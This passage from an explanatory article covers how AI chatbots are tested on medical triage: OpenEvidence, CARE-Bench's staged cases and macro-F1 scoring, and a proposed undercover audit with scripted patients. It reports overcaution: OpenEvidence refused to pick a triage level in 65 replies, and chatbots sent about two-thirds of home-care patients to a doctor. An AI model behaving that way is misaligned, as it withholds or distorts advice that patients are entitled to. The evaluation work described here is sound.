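OpenEvidence under-triaged 25% of emergencies when the vignettes left out measurements and none when they included them. ChatGPT Health did slightly worse on emergencies with measurements than without, but with four vignettes that difference could easily be due to chance.

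OpenEvidence refused to choose a triage level in 65 of the 960 replies, all to patients with mild problems and no measurements. Its accuracy on cases with one correct level was 71.3%, excluding refusals. Counting refusals as wrong lowers this to about 67%, almost the same as ChatGPT Health's 66%. Overall accuracy would then not show the difference in missed emergencies, which matters much more to patients.

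The comparison is good evidence that the system affects triage results as well as the test format, but not that OpenEvidence is safe for the public. It covers only the same two emergency illnesses, and OpenEvidence is designed for doctors, who can recognize bad advice more easily than patients can.

### Revealing the symptoms in stages

In *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), asking a question can be the right answer. The test has 500 cases, adapted from consultations and medical questions and split into 1,059 stages. At each stage, the model sees everything the patient has revealed so far and writes a reply. GPT-5.5 then classifies the reply as asking for needed information, advising self-care, recommending non-urgent care or recommending urgent care.

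For example, a patient first reports abdominal pain and frequent urination. At the next stage, she says that a clinic found blood in her urine and that she nearly faints when she stands up. The correct action is now urgent care.

The team tested 11 models on 269 stages that it had held back, first with only the patient's words and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do. The main score was macro-F1, which calculates F1 for each of the four actions and averages the results:

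F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of replies classified as taking an action in which that action was correct, and recall is the share of stages calling for an action in which the model took it. The models scored 31.2 to 50.4 out of 100 without the instruction and 46.9 to 63.4 with it.

Models did worst when they needed to ask for more information. On average, they asked in 19.0% of these stages without the instruction and 33.5% with it. When they didn't ask, they most often recommended non-urgent care. The instruction made models more likely to recommend care, but not always at the right time. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases, the fewest of any model, but recommended professional care in 56.9% of the stages where it was not yet warranted.

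OpenAI reported that its model asked for context in over 80% of the concerning cases. That seems to conflict with the CARE-Bench figure because the two measure different things. OpenAI apparently counted any request for context, while CARE-Bench gives each reply one label. For example, a reply to a dizzy patient might advise lying down, list emergency warning signs and finish with four questions. The questions are the right ones, but a dizzy person may not read that far. The test also limited replies to about 225 words, which may have cut off some questions at the end.

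Models scored higher when they saw all the information at once. On the public half of the held-out cases, average accuracy with the instruction was 58.4% across all stages and 73.9% at the last stage. Models got every stage right in 34.9% of cases. Unlike earlier stages, the last stages rarely call for more questions, so the extra information doesn't explain all of the improvement.

CARE-Bench comes closer to a conversation than a single vignette does, but the patient's messages stay the same whatever the model asks or advises. Each stage is one message containing all the patient's information so far, without the model's earlier replies. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases, classified the replies and was one of the models tested. Two human reviewers agreed with 95% and 85% of its labels in a sample of 120 replies.

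### What an undercover conversation would add

None of these tests lets the patient answer the chatbot and then scores what it finally recommends. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a conversation with scripted answers the most important missing experiment in this research. An undercover audit would run that experiment on the product patients use.

In the ketoacidosis case, this would resolve the argument about scoring. A tester could open by saying that he is 23, has been very thirsty all day and feels a bit sick. If the chatbot asks about other illnesses, he mentions type 1 diabetes. If it tells him to check his blood sugar and ketones, he reports high readings from the script. Advice to go to hospital "if your ketones are high" then applies to him. The chatbot has managed the case correctly if it now sends him to the emergency department, and has under-triaged it if it suggests seeing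 a doctor tomorrow.

Some real patients will have no ketone strips, so in a second version of the script the tester should say that he can't check. Researchers should also score the first reply separately, because some users will act on it and never come back. If a chatbot starts with "drink some water and rest" and reaches the right answer four messages later, scoring only its final recommendation would understate the danger.

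The audit would also need harmless cases that start the same way, such as thirst after a long run on a hot day. ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence both told about two-thirds of patients who needed only home care to see a doctor, and a test made up only of emergencies would reward this over-referral. The audit would need many more than two emergency illnesses as well.

Testing the app can reveal failures that testing through a developer interface would miss. The ChatGPT Health website adds a banner with a crisis helpline to some replies. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the banner appeared in all 16 replies to one patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none when they added normal laboratory results to the same case. In another case, it appeared more often with laboratory results than without, so its behaviour was unpredictable. Fraile Navarro's team could not have seen this problem because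 the banner is part of the product, not the model.

The app also includes the company's hidden instructions, which can change triage considerably. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and choose one of four levels of care, GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy on the patients' messages was 90.0%, up from 74.2% in free text without the instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. An undercover conversation would also avoid lettered options, which may reveal that the conversation is a test.

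Finally, researchers could use the same scripts with telephone advice lines or online doctors who don't know which callers are testers. None of the triage tests described here compared chatbots with human clinicians. Doctors' answers would show whether patients get worse advice from the chatbot than from a doctor. They could not settle whether the asthma patient needs the emergency department, because doctors often do less for undercover patients than they recommend in vignettes.
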